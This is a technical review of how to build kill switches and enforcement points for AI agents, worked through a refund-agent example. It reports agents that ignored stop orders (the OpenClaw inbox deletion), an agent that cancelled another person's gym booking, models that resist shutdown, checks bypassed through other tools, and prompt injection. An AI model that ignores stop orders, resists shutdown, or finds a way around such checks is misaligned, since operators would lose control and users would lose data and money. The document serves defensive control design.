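*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) measured the delay on working software. The broker is a program that makes changes to cloud systems on behalf of AI agents, which have no passwords for those systems and need a signed certificate for each change. Each certificate includes the value of a central counter at the time of issue, and the broker refuses the certificate if the counter has since gone up. Raising the counter by one therefore cancels all outstanding certificates at once.

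The broker polls the counter every 5 seconds and checks certificates against a local copy of its value. He and Yu queued certificates, raised the counter and timed how long the broker took to refuse every request. The longest delay was 5.2 seconds and the mean was 2.6. If stop orders come at random moments between polls, the average wait should be half the interval, or 2.5 seconds, and the longest should be 5 seconds plus the network delay. The measurements fit this closely, so a company can probably estimate its own delay from its polling interval if no content network or other cache adds to it.

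These figures cover only how soon the broker refuses new requests. To make a change, the broker obtains a temporary credential, which lasts 60 seconds on Kubernetes and 900 seconds on AWS, the shortest time AWS allows. Raising the counter would not cancel a stolen credential, although the broker restricts what each credential can do.

### What each method means for the refund agent

The table applies these methods to the company's 20 workers and assumes that no other cache adds to the delay.

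| Method | Refunds after the stop order, at most | Money, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Polling every 60 seconds | 600 | $24,000 |
| Allowance of 10 refunds per worker | 200 | $8,000 |
| Lease of 10 seconds | 100 | $4,000 |
| Polling every 5 seconds | 50 | $2,000 |
| Live read before each refund | About 20 | $800 |
| Push that arrives within 1 second | 10 | $400 |

The rows for polling, push and leases count refunds at the average rate. Refunds that had already passed their check could add as many as 20 to each of these rows, and they make up all 20 refunds in the live read row.

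Push and live reads are therefore about equally fast when everything works. But if a message goes missing under push, a worker that has lost its connection can keep paying refunds based on an old value, and after five minutes the 20 workers could have paid 3,000 refunds. A worker that uses live reads has no old value to fall back on, so it detects the failed read, and the company can decide in advance what it should do in that case.

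The allowance lets through more refunds than 5-second polling here because the workers are slow. Each takes 20 seconds to use up its 10 refunds. If the company made the workers ten times faster, 5-second polling would let through 500 refunds, while the allowance would still let through only 200.

### The cost of a live read

Vendors keep a local copy mainly for speed. In He and Yu's broker, checking the local copy of the counter takes 0.03 milliseconds, while fetching the current value typically takes 2.4 milliseconds. About 99% of fetches take less than about 4 milliseconds. A refund worker spends 2 seconds on each refund, so a typical fetch would slow it by about 0.1%.

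He and Yu's machines shared a private network in one region. A read over the internet takes longer. Kameleoon says it takes at least 20 milliseconds and sometimes hundreds, which is why its library decides locally. Kameleoon is concerned with web pages, where a visitor is waiting. A 20-millisecond read would slow a refund worker by 1% and a 200-millisecond read by 10%, which the company might notice. The company could avoid most of that delay by keeping the switch in a database near the workers.

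In *How do agents change runtime control?*, Casalboni (2026) argues for local checks even for agents. Casalboni, who works for Unleash, a vendor whose flags are checked locally, writes that a control is often bypassed or disabled if it makes the agent wait for a central server. That is a serious concern for a slow control, but it seems a weak reason to avoid a 2.4-millisecond read when the agent already waits seconds for its model. Casalboni also writes that a changed rule reaches the library on its normal refresh cycle unless the customer uses streaming.

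Before each action, He and Yu's broker already queries the cloud provider to check that the system it is about to change is still in the expected state. This query takes 12.1 milliseconds on Kubernetes and 85.3 on AWS. A live read of the counter would add 2.4 milliseconds to a total overhead of 28.2 on Kubernetes or 136.9 on AWS, and would remove most of the 5-second delay.

Live reads also put load on the store. He and Yu warn that even polling every 5 seconds could overload the central service if a company ran thousands of brokers. Whether live reads create more traffic than polling depends on how often the agents act. The 20 refund workers would make 10 live reads a second, compared with 4 requests a second if each polled every 5 seconds. If each worker paid only one refund a minute, the 20 together would make one live read every 3 seconds, while polling would still take 4 requests a second.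 For an agent that acts less often than it would poll, live reads are more current and require fewer requests.

The read has to reach the main store to justify the delay it adds. A worker that queries Cloudflare's store before each refund sends a request over the network and may still get a value that is 60 seconds old. A replica that is 3 seconds behind would let through about 30 more refunds after a stop order. Programmers often send reads to the nearest replica by default because it is quicker, but they should make an exception for this value.

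### When a cached value is good enough

An agent that performs 10,000 operations a second, one after another, can't wait 2.4 milliseconds before each one. An allowance for a fixed number of actions suits it better. Parakhin calculates that 2% of operations need a renewal if each allowance covers 50 actions, and 10% if it covers 10. Parakhin advises against credentials limited only by time for any agent faster than about 10 operations a second. A refund worker performs about one operation every two seconds, which is well below that threshold.

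Caching is also reasonable for actions that are easy to undo. Metere's system always allows reversible actions and requires a current lease only for irreversible ones. The refund agent could use a local copy when it looks up an order or drafts a reply, and read the live value only before it pays a refund. That would reduce live reads without weakening control over payments.

Some agents do harm so slowly that a delay of a minute hardly matters. *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met* recommends a push-updated switch for agents that do irreversible damage with every call, but says that an agent running a nightly batch job probably doesn't need one. With 60-second polling, the refund agent could lose $24,000 after a stop order, but an agent that sorts 10 support tickets a minute into the wrong folders would leave staff with only 10 more to move.

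## Where the check has to sit

A live read stops a refund only if the component that reads the switch can also refuse the payment, and only if the refund cannot reach the payment provider by another route. Both conditions depend on where the company puts the check.

### Complete mediation

In security engineering, a system has complete mediation if every path to an effect passes through an enforcement point. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper on access control in multi-user computers, lists complete mediation as one of eight design principles. The principle requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized, including during startup, recovery from failure, shutdown and maintenance.

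The refund company therefore has to list every route by which the agent could pay a customer. Besides the refund tool, there might be a tool that issues store credit, a queue that repeats failed payments, and a database table from which a nightly job makes transfers. If only the refund tool checks the switch, a stop order leaves the other three routes open. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that nobody notices an unwanted path in normal use, because normal use rarely includes attempts to take it.

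Agents make overlooked paths more dangerous because they can find paths that no programmer planned. Willison (2026), in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, quotes a message from OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its user's own computer and takes orders through messaging apps. The agent had found that a gym's booking system did not check who was canceling a reservation. It canceled the place of the first person on the waiting list and told its user, who had been fourth, that they were now third.

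Saltzer and Schroeder also advise skepticism about caching the result of an authority check to save time, because the system must update every cached result when the authority changes. A flag library's local copy, an approval in an agent's journal, and a payment token that a worker keeps for 15 minutes are all cached results. Each saves a lookup, but a stop order has to reach all of them.

The paper also discusses an owner who withdraws access to a file while somebody is using it. Letting that person finish may be unacceptable if the file turns out to contain sensitive data, but cutting them off may severely disrupt their work. A company that installs a kill switch has decided to accept the disruption.

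### One refund through five places

Suppose an operator has stopped all refunds. A minute later, the model reads a complaint, applies the wrong sentence in the refund policy and decides to pay $40.

The company could put the check in the model's prompt, the text the model receives each time it is called. The prompt might include the current state of the switch and an instruction not to issue refunds while the switch reads "stop". But if the model requests a refund anyway, the harness pays it, because nothing checks the switch after the model makes its request. A complaint could also contain text that tells the model to ignore the instruction (prompt injection).

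A hook is a function that the agent's program runs before a tool call. When the model requests the refund, the hook reads the switch and, if it is set to stop, raises an error, so the payment function doesn't run whether or not the model complies. But a hook protects only the calls that programmers have attached it to. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) mentions an agent that got past an in-program check by carrying out the same action through a different tool. A hook also shares the program's memory, so an agent that can run code inside that program can replace the hook with one that allows every call.

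A gateway is a separate program between the agent and its tools. The company moves the payment password from the workers to the gateway. A worker sends its $40 request to the gateway, which reads the switch and refuses. When the switch permits refunds, the gateway adds the password and forwards the request to the payment provider. Code in the worker cannot alter the gateway, and a worker that bypasses the gateway has no password to pay with. A worker can still avoid the check if it has another way to pay, such as an old copy of the password in a settings file.

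The check can also sit in the service that issues credentials or the one that makes the payment. A credential service would give a worker a short-lived token for each refund and stop issuing them after the stop order, but earlier tokens would still work until they expired. A payment service that reads the switch just before it moves the money would block the refund whichever tool, script or worker it came from. The refund company can't add a check to a payment provider's software, but it can usually cancel the agent's key with the provider. This stops the agent without stopping human staff, as long as they use a different key.

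| Place of the check | If the model does not comply | If there is a second path | If the agent runs its own code | A bug that defeats the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The refund goes out | The refund goes out | The refund goes out | The harness drops the instruction |
| Hook in the agent's program | Refused | The refund goes out | The code can remove the hook | Programmers forget to attach the hook to a tool |
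| Gateway | Refused | The refund goes out if the worker has another password | Refused if the worker has no password | The gateway misreads the switch |
| Credential service | Refused, unless the worker already has a token | The refund goes out if another credential works | Refused, unless the worker already has a token | The service issues tokens that last too long |
| Payment service | Refused | Refused, unless another service can pay | Refused | The service skips the check for some types of payment |

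For most companies, a gateway is probably the best main check because they can build it themselves and it does not depend on the agent's program. A hook is still useful as an addition because it takes little work to add and can inspect steps that stay inside the agent's program and never reach the gateway.

A hook that gets each decision from a separate server is still a hook, not a gateway, because the agent's own program has to call the server and obey the answer. Dobrin and Chmiel discuss one such design from a Microsoft community blog. The design comes with sound advice to leave no path to a tool that avoids the call, but nothing in the design enforces it.

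A gateway also helps when an agent has delegated work. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* warns that killing a parent agent does not recall the agents it has given tasks to. If they all have to pay through the same gateway, the operator can stop their payments without finding each one.

### The OpenClaw e-mail case

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told an OpenClaw agent in chat to stop deleting her e-mail, but it kept going. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Yue had tried the agent in a test inbox for weeks without trouble. She then gave it her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. The inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier parts of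 a conversation to make room for new ones. Yue wrote that the agent lost her instruction to wait during compaction.

Willison describes Yue's screenshot of the chat, in which she asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept running commands. Yue could not stop it from her phone. She ran to the computer hosting it, a Mac mini, and ended its processes there, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.

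It is unclear how much e-mail she lost. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent tried to delete e-mails. At least one command in the screenshot was meant to move messages to the trash, where they may have been recoverable. All of these accounts are based on Yue's own posts.

OpenClaw did have a stop command. Tom's Hardware reports that commenters told Yue a plain "stop" was hard-coded into the software. Her longer messages apparently went to the model as ordinary conversation. A release just after the incident added stop phrases such as "stop openclaw", according to the Openclaw Newsletter. The list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now includes all three orders that Yue typed.

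OpenClaw now ends the run when the user sends a message on its list of stop phrases, but by default any other message, such as "stop deleting my e-mails", only guides the model the next time the software calls it. Users type both kinds of message in the same chat window, so in an emergency they have to remember which phrases work. The documented way to end commands running in the background is to ask the agent, which also relies on the model. A stop button that made every further command fail would not depend on the user's wording or on the model.

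### Why a stop should not depend on the model

In Yue's account, the agent lost one instruction and did not act on three more, but nothing suggests that it was resisting her. Similarly, models in Munirathinam's tests often acknowledged a halt notice and then finished the job anyway.

Lee, Kim and Park, in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tested whether text on a web page can stop an agent that is carrying out a harmful task. They put the text on the second page that each agent visited, so that every agent that had not already refused the task would read it. The two most effective of their four texts immediately stopped about 47% and 46% of these agents, on average. Results varied about fivefold between models. Across all four texts, an average of 46% of agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stopped, compared with 9% of those using Google's Gemma 4.

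Stopping an agent with text on a web page is harder than stopping it with an operator's order, because a well-designed agent should distrust instructions it finds on web pages. But the texts also stopped agents with harmless tasks. Agents using GPT-5.2 completed 79% of these tasks without any stop text, 22% with one of the two most effective texts, and less than 1% with the other. A stop order that works through text can therefore fail when the operator needs it, and outsiders can use one to stop an agent that is doing harmless work.

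Researchers have also found that some leading models act to prevent their own shutdown, as Dobrin and Chmiel note. Stanford Law School argues that this does not require intent, because an agent optimizing for a goal can treat shutdown as one more obstacle. An enforcement point outside the agent blocks the refund whether the model misunderstood, forgot or is resisting.

The model's cooperation is still useful after the gateway refuses a refund. The refusal can include a message that refunds are suspended, so that the model tells customers to expect a delay instead of trying again or looking for another way to pay them.

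### Keeping the agent from changing the switch

None of this helps if the agent can set the switch back to "run". Saltzer and Schroeder explain how to look for this problem by asking whether a user named O'Hara could somehow access a certain file. One has to check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change the list of people with access, whether O'Hara can change who may edit that list, and so on.

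For the refund agent, these checks might go as follows:

- **Can the agent change the switch?** If the switch is a row in the same database as the customers' orders, the password that lets the agent update an order may also let it update the switch.
- **Can it change who may use the switch?** An agent with an administrator's account could give itself permission.
- **Can it change the software that reads the switch?** An agent that helps engineers with their code might alter the gateway in the next release without touching the switch.

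The answer to all three must be no. The company can keep the switch in a separate store, give the workers no password that can write to it, and let only operators log in to change it. The gateway's code, its rules and its list of operators need the same protection. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an early hardware version of this, in which the protection mechanisms also protect themselves. A register limits each program to its own part of memory, and only a trusted supervisor program can change that register. Another mechanism prevents other programs from posing as the supervisor.

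### The Unfireable Safety Kernel

Dobrin and Chmiel, who work at ARYA Labs, propose four properties that a control over an agent should have:

1. It runs in a separate process. The agent cannot write to its code, settings, decision logic or stored data.
2. It decides before each consequential action takes effect, and it sits on the only path to that action.
3. It fails closed. Without a valid answer from the control the action does not happen, and the agent does not start if it cannot reach the control.
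4. It leaves signed evidence outside the agent's reach. Every allowed action adds an entry to a log, signed with a key that the control itself does not hold.

The log does not stop anything, but it can show afterwards which refunds the control allowed and when. It also helps to find second paths, because a refund that the payment provider lists but the log does not went around the control. Dobrin and Chmiel run a background program that looks for such actions.

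The Unfireable Safety Kernel is an open-source program designed to have all four properties. Its request types are fixed when engineers compile it, so an agent cannot add new ones at runtime. A separate program holds the rules that can still change, such as which code modules a worker may load. The kernel screens each change before passing it on, but it accepts changes from workers. A kill switch should not accept changes through a channel that workers can use.

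Dobrin and Chmiel tested the kernel on a replica of a system that modifies its own software, and added an adversary designed to escape control. The adversary attempted 1,000 modifications. The kernel refused all 704 that targeted safety-critical parts and allowed the 296 harmless ones. With the kill switch on, it refused 300 further modifications, including 91 harmless ones, as intended. These results cover only the types of attack that Dobrin and Chmiel thought of, and they have not yet commissioned outside experts to attack a live installation. The test also assumed that the adversary could not read the operator's signing key or change the settings of the program that holds the rules. The company would have to secure the key and the settings itself.

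The kernel also comes with a machine-checked proof, but the proof covers less than the name of the system might suggest. The kernel's client software includes a circuit breaker, which stops sending requests after repeated failures and tries again after a pause. A short function decides whether the next request may go out. It has three inputs:

- whether the breaker is in its normal, tripped or trial state
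- whether the pause is over
- whether a trial request is already under way

These inputs have only 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. The tool Kani verified that the function permits a request only in the normal state, after the pause, or in the trial state when no other trial request is under way. Dobrin and Chmiel also wrote an ordinary test that covers all 12 cases, so the proof adds little to the test. They also proved, in a simplified mathematical model, that a system set to fail closed passes a request only when the kernel has allowed it and no connection error has occurred.

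The Kani proof assumes that the function's inputs are correct. Dobrin and Chmiel say they still need to confirm that, under heavy load, the breaker correctly detects whether the kernel is reachable. They tested the code that applies the company's rules and the code that signs and verifies permissions, but did not prove either correct. The proof also doesn't show that the kernel is on the only path to an action, which depends on how each company installs it. For example, a refund worker with an old payment password could still pay refunds without going through the kernel, even if the kernel were fully verified.

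### Agents that run arbitrary commands

Coding agents are the hardest case. Most tools do one thing, so an enforcement point can recognize a refund by the tool's name. But a coding agent's main tool runs any command the model writes. The enforcement point might receive only an instruction to run a script, and that script could test code, pay a refund, or search the disk for the gateway's password.

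A single command can also contain many actions. Yue's agent deleted e-mails by running commands, and a comment in one of them read "# Keep looping until we clear everything old". If that command contained a loop, a check before each command would have read the switch once and then let the loop delete any number of messages. To stop the loop partway, the check would have to sit between the command and the e-mail service, or in the service itself.

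Dobrin and Chmiel recommend combining their kernel with a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can affect. The kernel decides which actions the agent may take, and the sandbox restricts their side effects. For a coding agent, a company could do the following:

- run the agent's commands in a sandbox that contains no passwords
- block all network connections except those through the gateway
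- run the gateway and the switch on a different machine
- have the stop order freeze the whole sandbox as well as block the gateway

Freezing the sandbox is necessary because a command can delete local files without using the network. The agent can still damage anything in the sandbox before the stop order, so the company should put only copies there. This arrangement also means the company trusts the sandbox instead of the agent's program, and sandboxes can have flaws too.

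While a kill switch is on, it can refuse every action, provided that all actions pass through the check. Blocking a list of dangerous commands would be much weaker, because an agent can write the same action in many ways. A kill switch also doesn't have to judge which actions are dangerous, which is difficult even for ordinary tools. In *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), a check before each tool call blocked between 87.5% and 91% of hazardous actions across 144 scenarios.

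### Delay and the single point of failure

Many engineers object to sending every action through a central gateway because it adds delay and one fault there can stop every agent.

The decision itself takes less than 10 microseconds, not counting network time, in the software that accompanies *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026). Heavy load can cause longer delays. When Dobrin and Chmiel sent their kernel 20 requests at a time, the slowest 1% took about half a second or more, and the kernel slowed down further with 100 at a time. It passed a separate test on production hardware that required 99% of requests to finish within 10 milliseconds. The 20 refund workers would rarely send all their requests at the same moment. Even if they did, about one refund in a hundred would take an extra half second or more, on top of the usual 2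 seconds.

Outages are a more serious problem. The company can run several copies of the gateway so that the others take over if one fails, but every copy depends on the same switch. If the gateway fails closed, a complete outage delays refunds instead of letting them through unchecked.

More layers of checks would make outages more common. Tallam proposes enforcing each decision at up to four levels (network, identity, device and data) and allowing the action only if every applicable level confirms it. A second path would have to get past all of them. But if each level works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all four work at once only 99.6% of the time. The agent would be unable to act for about 35 hours a year, compared with about 9 hours with a single level.

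Saltzer and Schroeder advise designers to minimize any mechanism on which all users depend, which is a reason to avoid a shared gateway. They also advise keeping protection mechanisms small and simple enough to inspect line by line, which is a reason to use one. The refund company can follow both principles by having the gateway only read the switch, add the password and forward the payment. Order lookups and draft replies can go directly to their tools, so a gateway outage would stop refunds but leave the agent able to answer customers.

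## Actions already under way when the stop order arrives

Even when a well-placed gateway reads the kill switch live before each refund, there is a short gap between the check and the payment. If an operator orders a stop ten milliseconds after the gateway has read "run", the gateway still sends the request and the provider pays the refund. During that gap, the refund is an in-flight action, meaning one that has passed its check but has not yet taken effect.

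### The race between check and effect

Programmers call this a race because the outcome depends on which of two events happens first. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied such races in AI agents, using 66 tasks from a benchmark with simulated banking, travel and office software. In 56 of them, a later step relied on data that an earlier step had read and that could change in between. An attacker can exploit this gap, but an ordinary change at the wrong moment has the same effect. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes later work that found the race in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change between an agent's plan and its action.

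The gap between the check and the action is longest when the model has to run in between. In one of Lilienthal and Hong's tests, an average of 1.7 seconds passed between two dependent tool calls, because the model had to process the first result before requesting the second call. When they fused the two tools into one, the gap shrank to 0.07 seconds.

The refund agent shouldn't check the switch with one tool and pay with another, because that could lengthen the gap between check and payment. Using the same figures, if the gap took up 1.7 seconds of each 2-second cycle, about 17 of the 20 workers would be in it at any moment, and a stop order would come too late to prevent their payments. With a gap of 0.07 seconds, fewer than one worker would be in it on average.

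Lilienthal and Hong also combined fused tools with rewritten prompts and an automatic monitor. The share of runs that contained a race fell from 12% to 8%, but with 66 tasks that is a drop from about eight to about five, which is too small to support a firm conclusion. The shorter gap is the more reliable result because it follows directly from removing a model call.

### Checking at the moment of commitment

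The gap closes completely only if the system that makes an effect permanent also checks permission in the same indivisible operation. Databases can do this with a transaction, a group of reads and writes that all succeed or all fail. If the refund company gives store credit from its own database, one transaction can lock the switch's record, read it and add the credit. The transaction fails if a stop order has already arrived, and a stop order that arrives during the transaction has to wait until the credit is recorded, so no credit can be added after the order takes effect.

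In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested commit-time authorization, which checks permission at the point where an action is committed, with several kinds of agent software. In runs with LangChain, a widely used agent framework, permission for a write was withdrawn after the model requested it but before the framework carried it out. The model had no turn in between, so it could not have reacted. Without the check, LangChain applied 28 such writes in 23 runs. With the check, it refused all 28. The check added less than 1 millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds.

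The problem also occurs in products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12, an approval did not cover the action the agent then carried out. In the other five, an approval remained valid after something it depended on had changed, for example after somebody rewrote the approved script.

A transaction cannot easily cover two systems with different owners. Santos-Grueiro instead has the approval service issue a reservation for one exact action. The reservation expires soon and works only once, and the system that performs the action marks it as used in the same operation as the write. An action reserved just before a stop order could still go ahead after the order, but only until the reservation expired.

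The refund company can't expect its payment provider to accept such reservations, but its gateway can block new refunds at once, finish sending the requests that have already passed their check, and only then confirm the stop. This may delay the confirmation by a second, but no refund leaves the gateway after it. If the gateway confirmed sooner, an operator might see "stopped" on the dashboard while a last request was still being sent.

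### Approvals that go stale before execution

Days can also pass between the check and the action taking effect if the check was a person's approval. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. The agent approves a claim for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval was correct when given, but it should no longer authorize any payment.

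One design separates an approval from an "allowance", the current permission to act on it. A controller records every fact and rule version the approval relied on. If any of them changes, the allowance lapses and the controller decides again. The controller also checks the allowance immediately before the payment and ensures that no new event can come between the check and the payment.

Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 scripted cases, in which 15 approvals later became invalid. The controller held back 14 of those actions, and the remaining one had already taken effect and needed compensation. The comparison system never rechecked approvals, so the replay illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure its advantage over other designs that check before execution.

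Under one of their rules, if a fact changes and then changes back, the old permission stays invalid. A kill switch with only the values "run" and "stop" breaks this rule. Suppose the refund agent approves a refund under the wrong policy at 1:59 and puts it in a queue. An operator stops refunds at 2:00, corrects the policy, and sets the switch back to "run" at 3:00. The queued refund then passes the check because the switch is set to "run" again.

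A counter that goes up with every stop order, like the one in He and Yu's broker, prevents a refund decided before the order from going through afterward. Each refund carries the value the counter had when the agent decided to issue it, called an epoch. If that value is 7, the stop order raises the counter to 8, and the gateway then accepts only refunds that carry an 8.

### Four failures in agent frameworks

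In *Stop Means Stop*, published in July 2026, the independent researcher Sajjad Khan tested whether the pause, cancel and timeout functions in six open-source agent frameworks deal with actions already under way, as companies that build on such frameworks may assume.

The tests used no AI model. Khan wrote a minimal program for each one, with ordinary functions in the model's place, because the question was how the framework schedules actions and not what a model decides. Each simulated action added a line to a log at the moment when it would have taken effect, and Khan fixed in advance what would count as a failure. There were four kinds:

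- An action runs during an approval pause. An agent requests an $800 refund, which needs approval, and a confirmation e-mail in the same step. The framework holds the refund but sends the e-mail. If the reviewer then rejects the refund, the customer has already read that it is coming.
- Completed work repeats on resume. One step pays a $10 credit and then asks for approval of a larger refund. When the reviewer approves, the framework runs the step again from its beginning and pays the $10 twice.
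- An action lands after cancellation. The framework reports that it has canceled the run, and a refund that was already in progress goes out afterwards.
- An action lands after a timeout. The framework reports that the time limit has passed, and the refund still goes out.

| Framework | Action runs during an approval pause | Work repeats on resume | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after a timeout |
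|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a separate thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, from a separate thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, from a separate thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, from a separate thread | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before actions | Not tested | Yes, from a separate thread | Yes, but it reports the timeout only afterwards |

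A refund function running on its own thread (a part of a program that runs alongside the rest) continues after the framework cancels the run, because Python cannot safely interrupt a thread from outside. Three of the frameworks could cancel the same function cleanly when it ran in Python's "async" style, in which a function regularly pauses to let other code run. An operator who presses "cancel" is unlikely to know which style each tool uses.

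The differences between frameworks show that designers can avoid some of these failures. Three frameworks avoid repeating work by saving the results of completed steps. OpenAI's does not allow a time limit on a tool that it cannot interrupt. Khan lets the maintainers decide which of the other results are bugs, and argues only that the names and documentation of these functions lead operators to expect more than they get.

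Khan then generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, each with one approval, to check whether the hand-written tests had caused the approval failure. All 577 actions that LangGraph had scheduled for the same step as the approval ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 that depended on the approval. LangGraph's pause therefore takes effect only after the current step ends. No reviewer could stop the actions in that step, because they finish before LangGraph returns control to anyone who could reject them.

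Moving to software that keeps a journal of completed steps solves only part of the problem. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a well-known product of this type. Its journal prevented repeated work, but the other three behaviors still occurred. Temporal's documentation says that cancellation needs the tool's cooperation, and a tool that regularly reported to Temporal's server did learn of the cancellation and stop in time.

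### How often real models cause the approval failure

The approval failure needs a model that requests the sensitive action and another one in the same reply. Khan therefore ran four models in LangGraph on three tasks that were known to provoke this, 300 runs per model. An action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs:

| Model | Runs in which an action took effect during the pause |
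|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |

Whenever a model put both requests in one reply, the action went through. The models' scores therefore differ only because some make parallel requests more often than others. DeepSeek's score is due to it usually making one request at a time, not to a working safeguard.

On more realistic tasks, the models mostly wrote one action at a time. Khan recorded GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. The models often looked up several things at once, but none of the 71 replies that changed something also included a lookup. GPT-4o wrote 52 of these replies and put two changes in 9 of them, while Claude never put two changes in one reply.

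When a task consisted of two independent actions, such as publishing software and notifying the team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 of Khan's runs. Many ordinary tasks need more than one change. The benchmark's own solutions include at least two in 39% of the shop tasks and 30% of the airline tasks. Issuing a refund and e-mailing the customer are also independent actions, so the refund company shouldn't count on its model to request them one at a time. Newer models may behave differently.

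Khan also found 13 public reports by other users of these frameworks. Six concerned repeated work, two concerned runs that continued after cancellation, and five concerned faulty handling of parallel approvals. None of those five mentioned an action that had taken effect during a pause. Tests have firmly established that this can happen, but how often it happens in companies' everyday use is unknown.

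### SoundGate, a fence outside the framework

Khan's repair is a separate program called SoundGate. Programmers put a short wrapper, 22 lines in Python, around each tool that has outside effects. Before the tool acts, the wrapper sends SoundGate the identity of the run, a key that names the action, such as "refund for order 4471", and whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then goes through these checks in order:

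1. If somebody has canceled the run, it refuses the action.
2. If it has already released the same action in this run, it refuses the action as a duplicate.
3. If a reviewer has rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a reviewer decides.
5. Otherwise it releases the action and records the release.

The tool acts only after SoundGate releases the action. When an operator cancels a run, SoundGate discards any actions it was holding for that run. A leftover thread can keep computing, but if it then tries to pay a refund, for example, SoundGate refuses the request. SoundGate therefore acts as a fence, which blocks work authorized before the stop order at the point where it would take effect. It handles timeouts the same way, as long as the software cancels the run in SoundGate when the time limit passes.

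The key has to stay the same when a framework repeats a step. If the wrapper generates a new key for each attempt, SoundGate can't detect the duplicate and releases the refund twice. If two different refunds share a key, such as two partial refunds for one order, SoundGate rejects the second. The company would notice a rejected refund sooner than a duplicate one, because a customer would complain.

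SoundGate let no action through during the pause in any of the 1,200 live runs. To see whether it also blocked legitimate work, Khan ran 20 of the benchmark's shop conversations with immediate approval of every change. SoundGate released all 20 changes, adding about 1.1 milliseconds to each, in conversations that lasted 30 to 40 seconds. If SoundGate writes every decision to disk before it answers, so that a crash can't erase a cancellation, the delay rises to roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds, or about half a percent of the 2 seconds a refund takes.

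Khan checked the decision logic more thoroughly than is usual for such software. Computer-checked proofs show that a mathematical model of SoundGate never releases an action twice and never releases one that has been rejected or cancelled. A separate tool searched all 75 million states of a small version for violations and found none. Khan then ran the real program and the model side by side on 12 million random operations, and their results always matched. This work exposed two bugs that ordinary tests had missed, one of which could release an action twice. The proofs cover only the model, and the evidence that the running program matches it comes from testing.

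All of this depends on complete mediation, meaning that every action must go through SoundGate. A tool without the wrapper skips that check and acts even after a cancellation. Khan's remedy is to have the operating system block every network connection from the tools except the one to SoundGate. A tool that programmers forgot to wrap then fails with an error the first time it is used, instead of paying refunds unnoticed. Actions that work through shared files need a separate block.

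SoundGate also leaves open the short gap described at the start of this section. A cancellation that arrives after SoundGate releases an action but before the tool performs it does not stop the action. Only a check inside the payment system's transaction removes that gap. Because SoundGate cancels runs one by one, the refund company would have to cancel the runs of all 20 workers or add its own switch as another check before the five above.

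### Work that has left the agent

Stopping the 20 workers doesn't stop the queued payments, delegated tasks, issued tokens and scheduled jobs they left behind. Zhu and Wang give a counterexample showing that the usual signs of a stop can be misleading. Applied to the refund company, the agent reserves $500 with the payment provider and queues a message asking a payout service to use the money. An operator then cancels the agent's task and receives a reply that the cancellation succeeded. The operator also revokes the agent's token and sees that its process has exited. All three observations are correct, but a minute later the payout service takes the message from the queue and pays the $500.

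| What the operator observes | What can still act |
|---|---|
| The task's status is "canceled" | Agents that received part of the task, and payments already prepared |
| The token no longer works | Other tokens derived from it, and jobs that need no token to finish |
| The process has exited | Queued messages, scheduled jobs and work on other companies' servers |
| Each system reports that it has no work left | A message on its way from one system to another |

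The cancellation functions in the two main protocols for connecting agents, MCP (for tools) and A2A (for other agents), don't close this gap. Zhu and Wang note that both treat cancellation as a request that the remote system tries to carry out. This is sensible because no protocol can cancel work that has already gone too far, but it means a "canceled" reply is little evidence of whether the payment went through.

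A stop order shouldn't shut down everything the agent has touched, because the payout service also handles refunds that human staff approved, and those should go out. Zhu and Wang let shared work continue only if it has a second, valid permission that doesn't depend on the stopped agent. The system has to replace the old permission with the new one in a single operation and run the authorization check again. Otherwise, a payment that began under the agent's permission could continue just because someone relabeled it.

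### Epochs, fences and messages in transit

Zhu and Wang propose a procedure for stopping all work that depends on one permission. For the refund agent, it would go as follows:

1. A central record raises the agent's epoch from 7 to 8. From then on, nobody can issue or extend a permission under epoch 7. The record also fixes the list of messages that left under epoch 7, each with its own number.
2. Every system that can produce an effect installs a fence. The payout service, the payment gateway and the e-mail service each refuse any action under epoch 7 that reaches them after their fence is in place.
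3. Each system reports the epoch-7 actions that it accepted before its fence, with a receipt for every one. These have taken effect or will do so, and the company has to deal with them individually.
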